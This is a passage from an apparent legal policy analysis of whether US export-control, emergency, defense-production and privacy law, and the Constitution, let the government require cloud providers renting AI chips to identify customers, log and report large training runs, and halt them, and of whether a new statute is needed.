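
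Under the 2009 opinion, a provider that sent controlled software or unpublished technical manuals to a customer would still be exporting them. The limits on helping with missiles or chemical and biological weapons also applied to computing services if the provider knew what the customer was doing.

BIS also discussed computers exported under a license exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, in person or remotely. Those restrictions would still apply, it said, if the owner used the computer to provide a service that the export rules did not cover. BIS said they would not apply to clouds that drew on many machines at once, where nobody could tell which one a customer had reached.

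BIS therefore believed in 2009 that it could limit remote access as a condition of allowing a computer's export. Its practical reason for exempting cloud computing is also much weaker for a customer like Alder, which rents an identified block of 20,000 chips for three months.

### The rule BIS never enforced

The Biden administration tried to use chip exports to influence who could build AI around the world. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published on January 15, 2025, set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into three tiers, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). It also controlled the export of some models' weights. Companies generally had until May 15 to comply (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025), and some approved data centers would have had to meet baseline security requirements from January 2026.

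A worldwide license requirement would have given BIS considerable leverage over cloud providers, because any provider that needed a license or special authorization to build abroad would have had to accept its conditions.

In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. But BIS did not remove it from the regulations, and Morrison Foerster says it was then unclear which parts still applied. In the November 2026 rule, BIS rescinded most of the earlier rule, including the control on model weights, but kept its worldwide jurisdiction over foreign-made AI chips.

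For about 22 months, the regulations contained a rule that BIS never enforced. ECRA makes such reversals easy because it exempts BIS from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments first. A provider therefore cannot count on any particular rule lasting, even if the statute does.

### Customer checks as a condition of sale

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a narrower approach in January 2026, making it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licenses for these sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for exporters that meet certain conditions.

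Several of the conditions concern cloud services. The Chinese buyer must have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep prohibited users, such as military ones, from getting remote access to the chips. The exporter must describe these procedures to BIS and list any intended remote cloud customers that are located, or have their ultimate parent, in one of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out the chips, it may not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees.

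These conditions come close to a capability duty, since the buyer must have a screening system before the chips arrive. BIS could set them without a statute that orders anyone to build such a system, because it had the power to refuse the sale and offered to consider approval in return for the safeguards.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS already required a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies, even those operating in other countries. That requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 guidance that it applies worldwide, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The new rule deals with Chinese companies that rent the chips from someone else.

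The new section 744.24 requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if the supplier has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that provides a significant volume of computing power to a covered company. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will decide license applications case by case, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

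As in the customer-identification proposal, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a chip seller risks breaking the rule if it ignores signs that a new data center in Malaysia exists mainly to serve a Chinese developer. The test applies at the time of the transaction, so a seller that had no reason to suspect this would not break the rule if the data center took on such a customer a year later.

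#### How much computing power is significant

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its theoretical speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. At the rounded speed used in the DPA calculation, an H100 has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000.

| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of one chip | 16,000 | 36,000 |
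| Chips needed to reach the threshold | 750 | about 333 |
| Alder's 20,000 chips, as a multiple of the threshold | about 27 | 60 |

The threshold is low compared with frontier training runs. At 40 percent utilization, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that trigger the example duty's reporting requirement. The rule also depends on how much capacity a customer can use, not on what the customer does with it, so an operator does not have to estimate the size of a training run.

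An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several connected buildings. The rule counts "linked data centers" together if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The rule is less clear about whether to count several customers together. BIS refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in another to "companies", so a cautious operator would count all its customers from the embargoed countries together. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up computing power key issues for companies to raise in comments due by January 19, 2027.

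#### Chips already in place

The rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose a data center in Malaysia bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks and then agreed to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer. The chips would not move, but the operator would need a license because it was putting them to a restricted use. It would need one even if it had taken no part in the original export, and even if a foreign manufacturer had built the American chips into a server.

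Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such companies before the rule was published have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shopper or posts for a social media user. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could help large Chinese retail and social media companies, but an operator needs a way to tell when it applies.

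### What an operator has to be able to do

An operator has to know whether it needs a license, and for that it needs certain information about its customers. However, section 744.24 does not explicitly require it to build a monitoring system.

A data center operator has to find out where each large customer is headquartered and trace its ownership to the ultimate parent. BIS says data centers must perform "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership or control. The operator also has to add up the chips it makes available to each relevant customer across all its linked sites. A check at the start is not enough, because customers can expand their accounts or change owners.

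Providers' billing records already show how many chips each customer rents. It is harder to establish who owns a customer, especially if it is a reseller or a newly formed company in a third country. The rule also covers indirect access, so an operator that rents all its chips to a Singaporean reseller still has reason to ask who the reseller's customers are.

The recommender exemption is the most technically demanding part. An operator usually cannot read an encrypted workload, so it may have to rely on a contract and the customer's description of its work. It could look for patterns in how heavily the chips are used, but recommender systems also use AI models that need training. The rule thus gives operators a reason to develop ways to tell workloads apart, but it does not require any particular method.

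An operator with no Chinese customers could comply without building much, as long as it made reasonable checks before accepting new customers. An operator that served many companies across Asia would probably need a permanent system. The burden therefore depends on which business the operator chooses, unlike the burden of the example duty.

### Where the rule does not apply

Section 744.24 does not cover an American company training a model in Virginia, and very probably does not cover a Chinese company renting American chips there. The rule refers to data centers "wherever located", but it applies only to an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and selling and installing a chip in the United States is none of these. BIS describes the new restrictions as applying to "overseas data centers".

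As a result, a Chinese developer can trigger the rule by renting 1,000 H100s in Malaysia but not by renting them in Virginia. The 2024 customer-identification proposal would have covered the Virginia rental, but BIS never finalized it.

The rule also does not cover most foreign customers. If Alder were a German company with a German parent, a data center in France could rent it any number of chips without a license under section 744.24.

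BIS separately imposed a license requirement on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in those countries without this license if the supplier files certain reports. This exclusion helps Amazon, Microsoft and Google build there, but it does not exempt them from section 744.24 if they rent those chips to Chinese companies above the threshold.

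### The argument about earlier deployments

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese companies already needed a license to obtain the chips directly. That is reasonable as policy, but it doesn't settle the legal question of whether a data center operator was already breaking the rules if it bought chips without a license and rented them to a Chinese company before November 2026.

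Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the status of such deployments "significant but contestable". An operator would argue that its conduct was allowed under BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions. BIS could answer that those opinions concerned renting out computers and did not allow anyone to buy restricted chips on a Chinese company's behalf. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), BIS also warned companies in 2025 that giving access to advanced chips for AI training could require a license if that access might support Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

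BIS's answer is fairly strong if the Chinese company arranged the purchase and took almost all the capacity, but weak if an independent operator bought the chips for many customers, one of which happened to be Chinese. The difference could be expensive because ECRA violations can bring civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction.

As of December 5, 2026, there appears to be no public lawsuit over the rule. BIS's authority is strongest for new shipments, because a chip that leaves the United States is plainly an export, and export law has long let the government refuse a license based on how the buyer will use an item. Wiley Rein thinks the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud services but doesn't entirely reverse it. BIS still does not treat renting out access to chips as an export in itself.

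For chips already abroad, BIS's authority depends on the term "in-country transfer". BIS can argue that an operator changes a chip's end use when it switches from serving Malaysian banks to serving a Chinese AI developer. The operator can reply that it is still the end user and still uses the chip to rent out computing power. BIS's reading is plausible but not obvious.

The 90-day deadline has the least support. If a data center keeps serving an existing Chinese customer, it is hard to identify any new transfer that requires a license. That may be why BIS threatened such data centers with future restrictions on chip supplies rather than penalties for the continued service. That threat is still serious because an operator that cannot buy new chips will soon fall behind its competitors.

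Anyone challenging the rule would also face a procedural obstacle. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited ECRA to skip prior notice and comment. ECRA also exempts BIS's actions from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, which were the basis of *Loper Bright*. A company would therefore probably have to show that BIS had acted entirely outside its statutory power, an argument courts rarely accept, or had violated the Constitution.

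### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, a bill in Congress, would let BIS regulate the rental of AI chips directly by adding "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The definition in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) covers a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction, through a network and from somewhere other than the item's location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

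Under the bill, the location of the chip would no longer matter. BIS could require a license for a Chinese developer in Shanghai to rent chips in Virginia, because that would count as remote access. The definition also includes access on a "negligent" basis, though it would not lower the standard for criminal liability. The bill does not expressly require providers to build anything, but a negligence standard could put considerable pressure on them to screen their customers, since ignorance would be a weaker defense.

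The House passed the bill 369–22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, after a committee approved it 51–0. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still lists it. An earlier version went to the same committee after the House passed it by voice vote in September 2024, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8152*. The current bill will die if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. In January 2026, Baker McKenzie thought the Senate might pass it by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that can be used only if no senator objects.

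#### Did BIS need the bill?

A company challenging the November rule could use the House debate against BIS. Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, said that as the laws and regulations stood, physical export controls did not apply to remote access. Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said the bill would give BIS "statutory authority". *Remote Access Bill Passes House* (2024), by the law firm Akin Gump, discussed the 2024 version of the bill and similarly stated that existing law let the government regulate exports of chips but not remote access to them.

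BIS could quote the same debate in its own favor. Amo also said that current law did not "explicitly" cover remote access, which leaves open the possibility that it does so implicitly. He credited the AI Diffusion Rule with taking steps against remote access, although BIS had issued that rule without any new statute. Courts give little weight to a bill that has passed only one house, and the members who spoke for this one had an incentive to emphasize the gap they wanted to close.

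The bill would give BIS authority over a foreign customer's rental of a chip in Virginia for ordinary commercial work, which ECRA does not now appear to provide. For a new chip bound for Malaysia, BIS can already regulate the shipment, and the bill would add a more direct method. The bill would be most useful for chips already abroad, because BIS would no longer have to describe a new rental as an in-country transfer.

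Neither ECRA nor the bill covers the American version of Alder, because the bill applies only to access by a "foreign person".

### The example duty under ECRA

ECRA's support for the example duty depends on where the chips are and who rents them. The table assumes that Alder is an ordinary commercial customer with no connection to weapons or foreign intelligence.

| Part of the duty | Chips abroad, Chinese customer | Chips in the US, Chinese customer | Chips in the US, American customer |
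|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Strong | Weak without the bill | None |
| Record | Strong | Weak without the bill | None |
| Report | Good as a license condition | Weak without the bill | None |
| Stop | Plausible as a license condition, but untested | Weak without the bill | None |

If Alder is Chinese and rents chips in Malaysia, the identification requirement is the easiest to defend. Section 744.24 already requires the operator to look for Alder's ultimate parent, and the January 2026 rule went further by requiring a description of the buyer's screening procedures. Export law also generally requires companies to keep records of controlled transactions for five years, so a requirement to keep logs would be familiar. BIS would have to add a requirement to estimate the number of operations, since section 744.24 covers only capacity.

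A requirement to report training runs would be new, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could make it a condition of the operator's license. BIS has good reason to ask what a Chinese company is doing with chips that could help train a military model. It also reads the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) as authorizing any other action necessary to carry out the statute, unless the law otherwise prohibits it.

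A one-hour shutdown system is harder to require, though BIS would be in a better position than under IEEPA. The operator already needs a license, and BIS could refuse to approve the rental unless the operator can cut it off quickly. The system would directly serve the license's purpose by preventing a forbidden use. Without such a condition, BIS could revoke the license or restrict future shipments, but neither would stop a running job within the hour.

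BIS could try to extend these conditions to more providers by requiring licenses for more countries, as the AI Diffusion Rule did. That would cover a larger share of the world's data centers, including those serving German or Brazilian customers, but not US data centers that rent only to American companies.

ECRA is the easiest of these statutes to administer. BIS already has licensing officers and investigators, and it can deny a violator access to controlled American items. For a cloud provider that needs new chips every year, losing that access would be far worse than CALEA's $10,000 a day or the DPA's $10,000 fine. But BIS can deny access only to enforce duties that ECRA authorizes, and those duties do not cover the American version of Alder training its model in Virginia.

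## Limits set by privacy law and the Constitution

Even if one of these statutes lets BIS demand a report, the Stored Communications Act (SCA) may forbid the provider to send it. The SCA limits what companies that store or process data for the public may disclose about their customers. Congress passed it in 1986 as part of a wider electronic privacy law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022). The Constitution sets further limits, which Congress cannot repeal.

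### What the Stored Communications Act forbids

Under the Stored Communications Act, a covered provider may not knowingly give a record or other information about a customer to "any governmental entity," including the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), unless one of the act's exceptions applies.

The main exception is for legal process, and the process required depends on the category of information. BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, used these categories to analyze the reports in the 2024 customer-identification proposal (BSA 2024). The same categories apply to Alder.

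| Information about Alder | Category under the SCA | What BIS would need |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, means of payment, length and type of service | Basic subscriber information | A subpoena |
| Machines used, estimated number of operations | Other customer records | A court order |
| Code, training data, finished model | Contents | A warrant |

The court order is difficult to obtain because the government must give a judge specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. Training a large model is not a crime, so BIS would usually have no investigation to cite. It could therefore learn Alder's name more easily than the number of operations in Alder's run, and that number triggers the example duty's reporting requirement.

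BIS might avoid the court order by estimating the number itself, if a subpoena for the type and length of service showed which chips Alder had rented, how many and for how long. But a subpoena works only when officials already know which account to ask about, and a reporting duty is meant to tell them about accounts they have not heard of.

Other exceptions cover disclosures made with the customer's consent, disclosures needed to provide the service or protect the provider's property, and emergencies involving danger of death or serious injury. A president's declaration of a national emergency under IEEPA does not by itself satisfy the emergency exception. No exception covers a disclosure that an agency requires by regulation.

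### Whether the act covers rented AI chips

The SCA applies to "remote computing services", which it defines as providing the public with "computer storage or processing services" through an electronic communications system. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a nonprofit that works on digital privacy, told BIS that most cloud providers covered by its proposal would meet this definition. This is very probably right, since Alder pays for processing and reaches the machines over a network.

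The words "to the public" are open to interpretation. In 1998 a federal court in Illinois held that a company was not serving the public when it let a contractor's staff use its internal email system. Amazon plainly serves the public because almost anyone can open an account, but a company that builds one data center for one AI developer under a negotiated contract may not. Some of the largest training runs could therefore fall outside the act, though a provider would be taking a risk by assuming so.

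Usage logs are easier to classify because the phrase "record or other information pertaining to a subscriber" is broad enough to cover which machines Alder used and when. A report that named no one, such as a quarterly count of the provider's large training runs, might not pertain to any particular customer, but it would be of little use to officials who wanted to know who was training the models.

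Unlike IEEPA and ECRA, the SCA does not depend on the customer's nationality. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the SCA protected an Indian citizen's emails on Microsoft's American servers. The bar on disclosure is therefore the same whether Alder is German or American.

### Why a regulation cannot supply an exception

An agency cannot use a power from one statute to repeal another. If a BIS regulation required a provider to report Alder's training run, it would conflict with the SCA, which forbids the disclosure. The SCA would prevail unless BIS could point to an exception in it or to another statute that overrides it.

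BIS would probably argue that Congress authorized the disclosure through the reporting powers in IEEPA or section 705 of the DPA.

The Center for Democracy & Technology replied that IEEPA's general provisions cannot override detailed rules that Congress wrote for customer records. It cited an article by Robert Litt, a former general counsel of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and Richard Salgado, who once directed law enforcement and information security at Google. Congress also passed the SCA after both IEEPA and the DPA, which supports their argument. ECRA came later, in 2018, but courts rarely conclude that a later general law has implicitly repealed an earlier specific one.

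The SCA also restricts the government directly. Under section 2703, an agency may require a provider to disclose customer records "only when" it uses one of the listed methods, so BIS would have to explain how a regulation could authorize a method that Congress did not list.

BIS's best counterargument is that IEEPA protects anyone who complies with it in good faith, which suggests that Congress expected some orders to conflict with other obligations. The good-faith provision might well protect a provider if Alder sued it for disclosing the records, but it is weaker support for forcing an unwilling provider to disclose them.

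Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) and the Export Control Reform Act both allow subpoenas, which would satisfy the Stored Communications Act (SCA) for basic subscriber information. Neither provides for the court order that the SCA requires for other usage records. The case for requiring provider reports under section 705 is therefore weaker than the DPA's wording suggests.

#### Consent and self-reporting

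BIS could also rely on consent by licensing large rentals to certain foreign customers only if they agreed to let the provider report their training runs. A challenger would argue that consent given under government pressure is not genuine, and BIS could reply that the customer remained free not to rent. That reply is plausible, but it depends on BIS having the power to require a license, which it lacks when Alder is American and rents chips in Virginia.

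BSA suggested that foreign customers report their own use of computing power to the government, while providers check only that they have done so. The SCA restricts providers, not customers, so this would avoid most of the conflict. Under section 705, BIS could ask American developers for similar reports. But BIS could not routinely compare a customer's report with the provider's log without the customer's consent, so a dishonest customer would be harder to catch.

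### What commenters told the Commerce Department

Trade associations and civil liberties groups raised the same objection to the 2024 proposal. SIIA (2024), whose nearly 400 members include cloud providers, told BIS that neither an executive order nor an administrative rule could override a statute. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* described a direct conflict between the reporting duty and the SCA. The trade associations had a commercial interest in avoiding the duty, but the Center for Democracy & Technology, which also objected, did not. It supported the proposal's general goal of stopping foreign hackers from exploiting American servers.

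The Center for Democracy & Technology found no conflict between the SCA and the proposal's record-keeping requirements, because a provider that keeps a record has not disclosed it. That distinction helps BIS, but the Center still objected to the requirements on privacy grounds. Hackers could steal copies of passports that providers might hold, so it wanted providers to destroy such documents promptly after checking them. BSA wanted to cut the retention period from two years to 90 days.

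SIIA also argued that record keeping could be illegal, because continuously logging customers' IP addresses would require a "pen register", a tool for recording who communicates with whom, which generally needs a court order. This objection is weaker because the pen register law has exceptions for billing, operating a service and users who consent. It is weaker still against the example duty, which requires a log of machines and operations, not network addresses.

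The Commerce Department does not appear to have answered the concern about the Stored Communications Act (SCA). In the 2024 proposal, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to earlier comments about European and Californian privacy law by saying it had tried to make the rule consistent with "national and international obligations". It thought the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions. The Global Network Initiative complained that the proposal did not explain how to reconcile the reporting duty with the SCA. BIS appears never to have issued a final rule, so it has not had to reply.

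### The Cloud Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, have since proposed changing the SCA. Their Cloud Security Act, announced on June 26, 2026, would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. Existing law generally prohibits companies from disclosing customer content or records to the government, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) refers to "extraordinary legal risks" that discourage providers from making such disclosures.

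Like the House debate on the Remote Access Security Act, these statements would carry little weight in court, but they are useful evidence because both sponsors want providers to report more and still accept the legal objection that the industry made in 2024. If providers need a new exception to voluntarily report a suspected Chinese front company, BIS would struggle to justify requiring reports about customers it does not suspect of anything.

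The official record of the House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), H.R. 9546, describes the bill as providing "exceptions for notifications" about specified foreign entities. The record lists SCA sections 2702(b) and 2702(c), which contain the exceptions for contents and for customer records, and section 2711, which contains definitions, but not section 2703, which limits what the government can compel. The bill therefore appears to allow providers to make these notifications without giving BIS any new power to require them. The House referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee on June 30.

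Moolenaar said the bill would "require" providers to protect their products by verifying users' identities, whereas Gottheimer described voluntary reports. An earlier Gottheimer draft may explain the difference. The House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), dated January 11, would have required providers to verify foreign customers and notify the intelligence agencies if certain foreign entities were using their services. That draft did not mention the SCA. By June, Gottheimer had replaced the duty with a permission and added the exceptions that providers would need to use it.

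### Bank records and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. The closest precedent for the example duty is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), a challenge to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 by banks, a bank customer and the American Civil Liberties Union. The Act and its regulations required banks to record customers' identities, keep copies of many checks and report cash transactions above $10,000. The Supreme Court upheld these requirements 6–3.

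The Court held that making a bank keep records was not a search, because the government could see them only through existing legal process. It also rejected the banks' complaint that they were doing the government's investigative work, reasoning that a bank is a party to its customers' transactions and earns money from them. The same is true of a cloud provider that rents chips to Alder. *Shultz* therefore strongly supports the first two parts of the example duty, identifying customers and recording their workloads.

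It also supports the third part, but with more reservations. The Court allowed the reports on large cash transactions because the information was reasonable to request and the banks had no absolute right to keep their business secret. But Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, wrote separately that significantly extending the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions. Three other justices dissented, so five of the nine had doubts about reporting that went much further.

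The example duty's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would help it withstand a Fourth Amendment challenge, because few customers would cross it. The report would also concern a commercial transaction. A rule that required a report on every customer would be much more vulnerable. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law requiring Airbnb and a competitor to hand over monthly data on their hosts, finding that it probably violated the companies' Fourth Amendment rights.

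In *Shultz*, the Court did not decide whether customers could object to the domestic reports, because the customers in the case had not shown that they made any reportable transactions. Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court held that a bank customer had no protected interest in the bank's records. It narrowed that principle in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which generally requires the government to get a warrant for a week or more of a person's phone location history.

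Alder would have difficulty using *Carpenter* to protect its chip count, which reveals little about anyone's private life. It would have a stronger argument for its code and training data, because it has stored them with the provider without sharing them in any ordinary sense. McCutcheon (2024) goes further, arguing in *Impractical and Unconstitutional* that the SCA itself is unconstitutional after *Carpenter*. If courts agreed, BIS might need a warrant for some records that it can now get without one.

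### Hotel registers and inspections

BIS would also want to check that providers were keeping proper logs. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotel owners challenged a city ordinance that required them to record details about their guests and show the records to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection provision 5–4 because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment for refusing it.

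The owners did not challenge the duty to keep the register, and the Court left it in place, so *Patel* creates no legal risk for the identification and recording parts of the example duty. The risk would come from letting BIS inspectors arrive at a provider's office, demand Alder's log and penalize the provider on the spot for refusing.

BIS could avoid the problem by issuing a subpoena and letting the provider object before any penalty applied. The Court expected few hotel owners to object. It also said officers who feared tampering could guard the register while they waited for a hearing. BIS could similarly order a provider to preserve its logs. The SCA would still limit which records BIS could obtain by subpoena.

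The government has more freedom to inspect "closely regulated" industries, but the Supreme Court said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It declined to add hotels, even though hotels had long needed licenses and had to follow many local rules. Cloud computing has a much shorter history of regulation and does not obviously belong on the list.

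### Reports as compelled speech

A provider might also argue that a mandatory report violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. The strongest reply is that businesses routinely give regulators facts in tax returns, securities filings and safety reports. A provider reporting that Alder began a run on a certain date using 20,000 chips would not have to express an opinion or convey a message to the public.

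The objection is stronger if the form requires judgments. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report to the state on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court considered those reports to be more than neutral facts. The example duty's reports are safer because they depend on a count of operations, but a requirement to say whether Alder's model was "dangerous" might face the same objection as the California law.

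### What Congress can change

Congress can remove the SCA obstacle. Federal law already requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and the SCA contains an exception for those reports. A compute statute could likewise require providers to report large training runs, add an exception to section 2702 and adjust the limits in section 2703. It could cover American customers as well as foreign ones.

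A statute alone cannot authorize the kind of inspection the Supreme Court rejected in *Patel*, and calling the results of a warrantless search of private code a report does not make the search reasonable. Congress can avoid most of these problems by limiting reports to facts about very large computing runs and letting providers contest demands for their logs.

An order to stop Alder's run raises due process questions under the Fifth Amendment. *Shultz* and *Patel* don't settle whether the government can give a provider that order, because it is not mainly a demand for information. The government normally has to offer a hearing before it takes away someone's property, and Alder has a contractual right to use the chips. A one-hour deadline leaves no time for a hearing. The Supreme Court has allowed officials to act first in emergencies, as when it let Chicago seize spoiled poultry in 1908,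 so a statute could permit an immediate halt if the danger was urgent. It would still have to give Alder a prompt hearing afterward.

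## Whether a lasting capability duty needs a new statute

Congress could write a statute with such safeguards, but it would have less reason to do so if the government could impose an equally lasting duty under its existing powers.

### Four ways a duty can end

A capability duty is durable if it can survive four separate threats:

- **Revocation:** A later president can cancel an executive order alone, and agencies can withdraw the rules that depended on it.
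- **Expiry:** The law behind the duty can lapse. During a lapse of the DPA, for example, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts, though they can arguably still place rated orders under contracts they have already awarded, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders*.
- **Defeat in court:** President Trump's first IEEPA tariffs had been in force for about a year when the Supreme Court held that the statute did not authorize them.
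- **Non-enforcement:** Officials can leave a rule in the regulations and ignore it, as BIS did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

The table shows how these threats apply to the example duty. CALEA's ratings are for wiretap capability at telephone and internet carriers, because the act does not cover companies that rent out AI chips.

| Legal basis | Revocation | Expiry | Defeat in court | Non-enforcement |
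|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALEA | Low: only Congress can repeal the duty to build | None: no sunset | Low: the D.C. Circuit upheld its extension to broadband | Moderate |
| IEEPA | High: depends on executive orders | Low: presidents routinely renew emergencies | Low for identifying foreign customers; moderate for shutdown systems; very high for American customers | High |
| DPA | High: depends on the President's instructions | High: due to lapse on December 11, 2026 | Low for temporary reports; moderate for permanent ones; very high for shutdown systems | High |
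| ECRA | High: BIS can withdraw a rule without taking comments first | None: no sunset | Low for conditions on new chip exports; very high for American customers | High |
| Contracts and leases | High for future terms; low for those already signed | Terms end with the contract | Low for the government's own work; moderate to high beyond it | Moderate |
| New compute statute | Low: only Congress can repeal it | None, unless Congress adds a sunset | Low on authority, but constitutional limits remain | Moderate |

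A duty created by a new statute would be much harder to revoke than one created under existing powers, but only somewhat harder to leave unenforced. In 2024 Congress passed a law that made it illegal for American companies to host TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025. Three days later, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and then extended the pause several times. Companies went on hosting the app even though the law had no expiration date and no president could revoke it.

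### The argument for legislation

The case for a new statute has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Oversight systems take years of investment.
2. Companies underinvest in duties they expect to vanish.
3. Executive measures on computing power have been short-lived.
4. No existing statute plainly orders cloud providers to build these systems.
5. A lasting capability duty for cloud providers therefore needs a new statute.

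#### How long the systems take to build

Cloud providers would not need years to meet most of the example duty, since their billing records already hold much of the necessary information. Building a reliable way to halt one workload across thousands of chips within an hour would probably take longer. For comparison, broadband companies had 18 months to build wiretap capability, and telephone carriers had four years.

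The government may need more time to prepare than the providers do. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI without yet regulating it heavily. They point out that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers takes years. Reporting, by contrast, takes companies very little effort. Winter and Bullock estimate that the DPA reporting rule BIS proposed in 2024 would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

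A provider's reports are of little use if nobody at BIS can tell an ordinary training run from a worrying one. The premise is therefore true of the oversight system as a whole, although most of the delay would be on the government's side.

#### Whether companies wait out temporary duties

A provider might delay building a monitoring system because the duty to have one may not last. Suppose the system costs *C* to build, and operating without it costs the provider *F* a year in expected penalties. If the duty has a probability *p* of ending after each year, it will last 1/*p* years on average. Ignoring interest and running costs, the provider saves money by building the system only if *F*/*p* is greater than *C*.

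Let *C* be $30 million and *F* be $10 million:

- If the duty has a 50 percent chance of ending each year, the expected penalties are $10 million ÷ 0.5 = $20 million, so the provider does better to wait.
- If the chance is 10 percent, they are $10 million ÷ 0.1 = $100 million, so it does better to build.

These figures are invented, and the calculation gives a reason to expect underinvestment but doesn't show that it has happened. The premise can fail for a provider that could lose access to new AI chips, because its *F* is so large that even a short-lived export rule can make it invest. Providers will also build whatever helps them bill customers or catch fraud. The premise matters most for features that have no commercial use and carry modest penalties for noncompliance, such as a log of estimated operations kept under the DPA.

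#### How long executive measures have lasted

Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months. Executive Order 14141, which dealt with AI data centers on federal land, lasted 190 days. Four months after BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, the administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS appears never to have finalized the customer-identification rule.

Two measures are exceptions to this pattern. Executive Order 13984 has been in force since January 2021 but has not yet led to a binding rule. BIS's controls on exporting advanced AI chips to China date from October 2022, and presidents of both parties have kept them while repeatedly changing the details.

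Both measures target foreigners. Republicans and Democrats broadly agree on restricting China's access to American chips, but they have disagreed about monitoring American developers. Political agreement therefore seems to explain how long a measure lasts at least as well as its legal form does. A statute on domestic training runs would need some political agreement to pass. It could then better survive a change of opinion, because opponents would need majorities in both houses, and usually the president's signature, to repeal it.

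#### Whether any existing statute orders construction

CALEA imposes a lasting capability duty, but only on telephone and internet carriers. IEEPA and ECRA might support requiring cloud providers to build a shutdown system as a condition of serving certain foreign customers, but not if the customer is Alder, the start-up in the earlier examples, and it is American and rents its chips in Virginia.

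The Institute for Law & AI also considered section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the President, after proclaiming a war or national emergency, close or take control of certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. Those devices arguably include most of the computers in a data center, which would give the government a crude way to stop a training run. The Institute doubts that a president will use the power this way or that courts would allow it. Ball and Frazier think the act would be a strained basis for vetting AI models. Even on the broadest reading, section 606(c) would let the President close a data center but not make its owner install a system for halting one job inside it.

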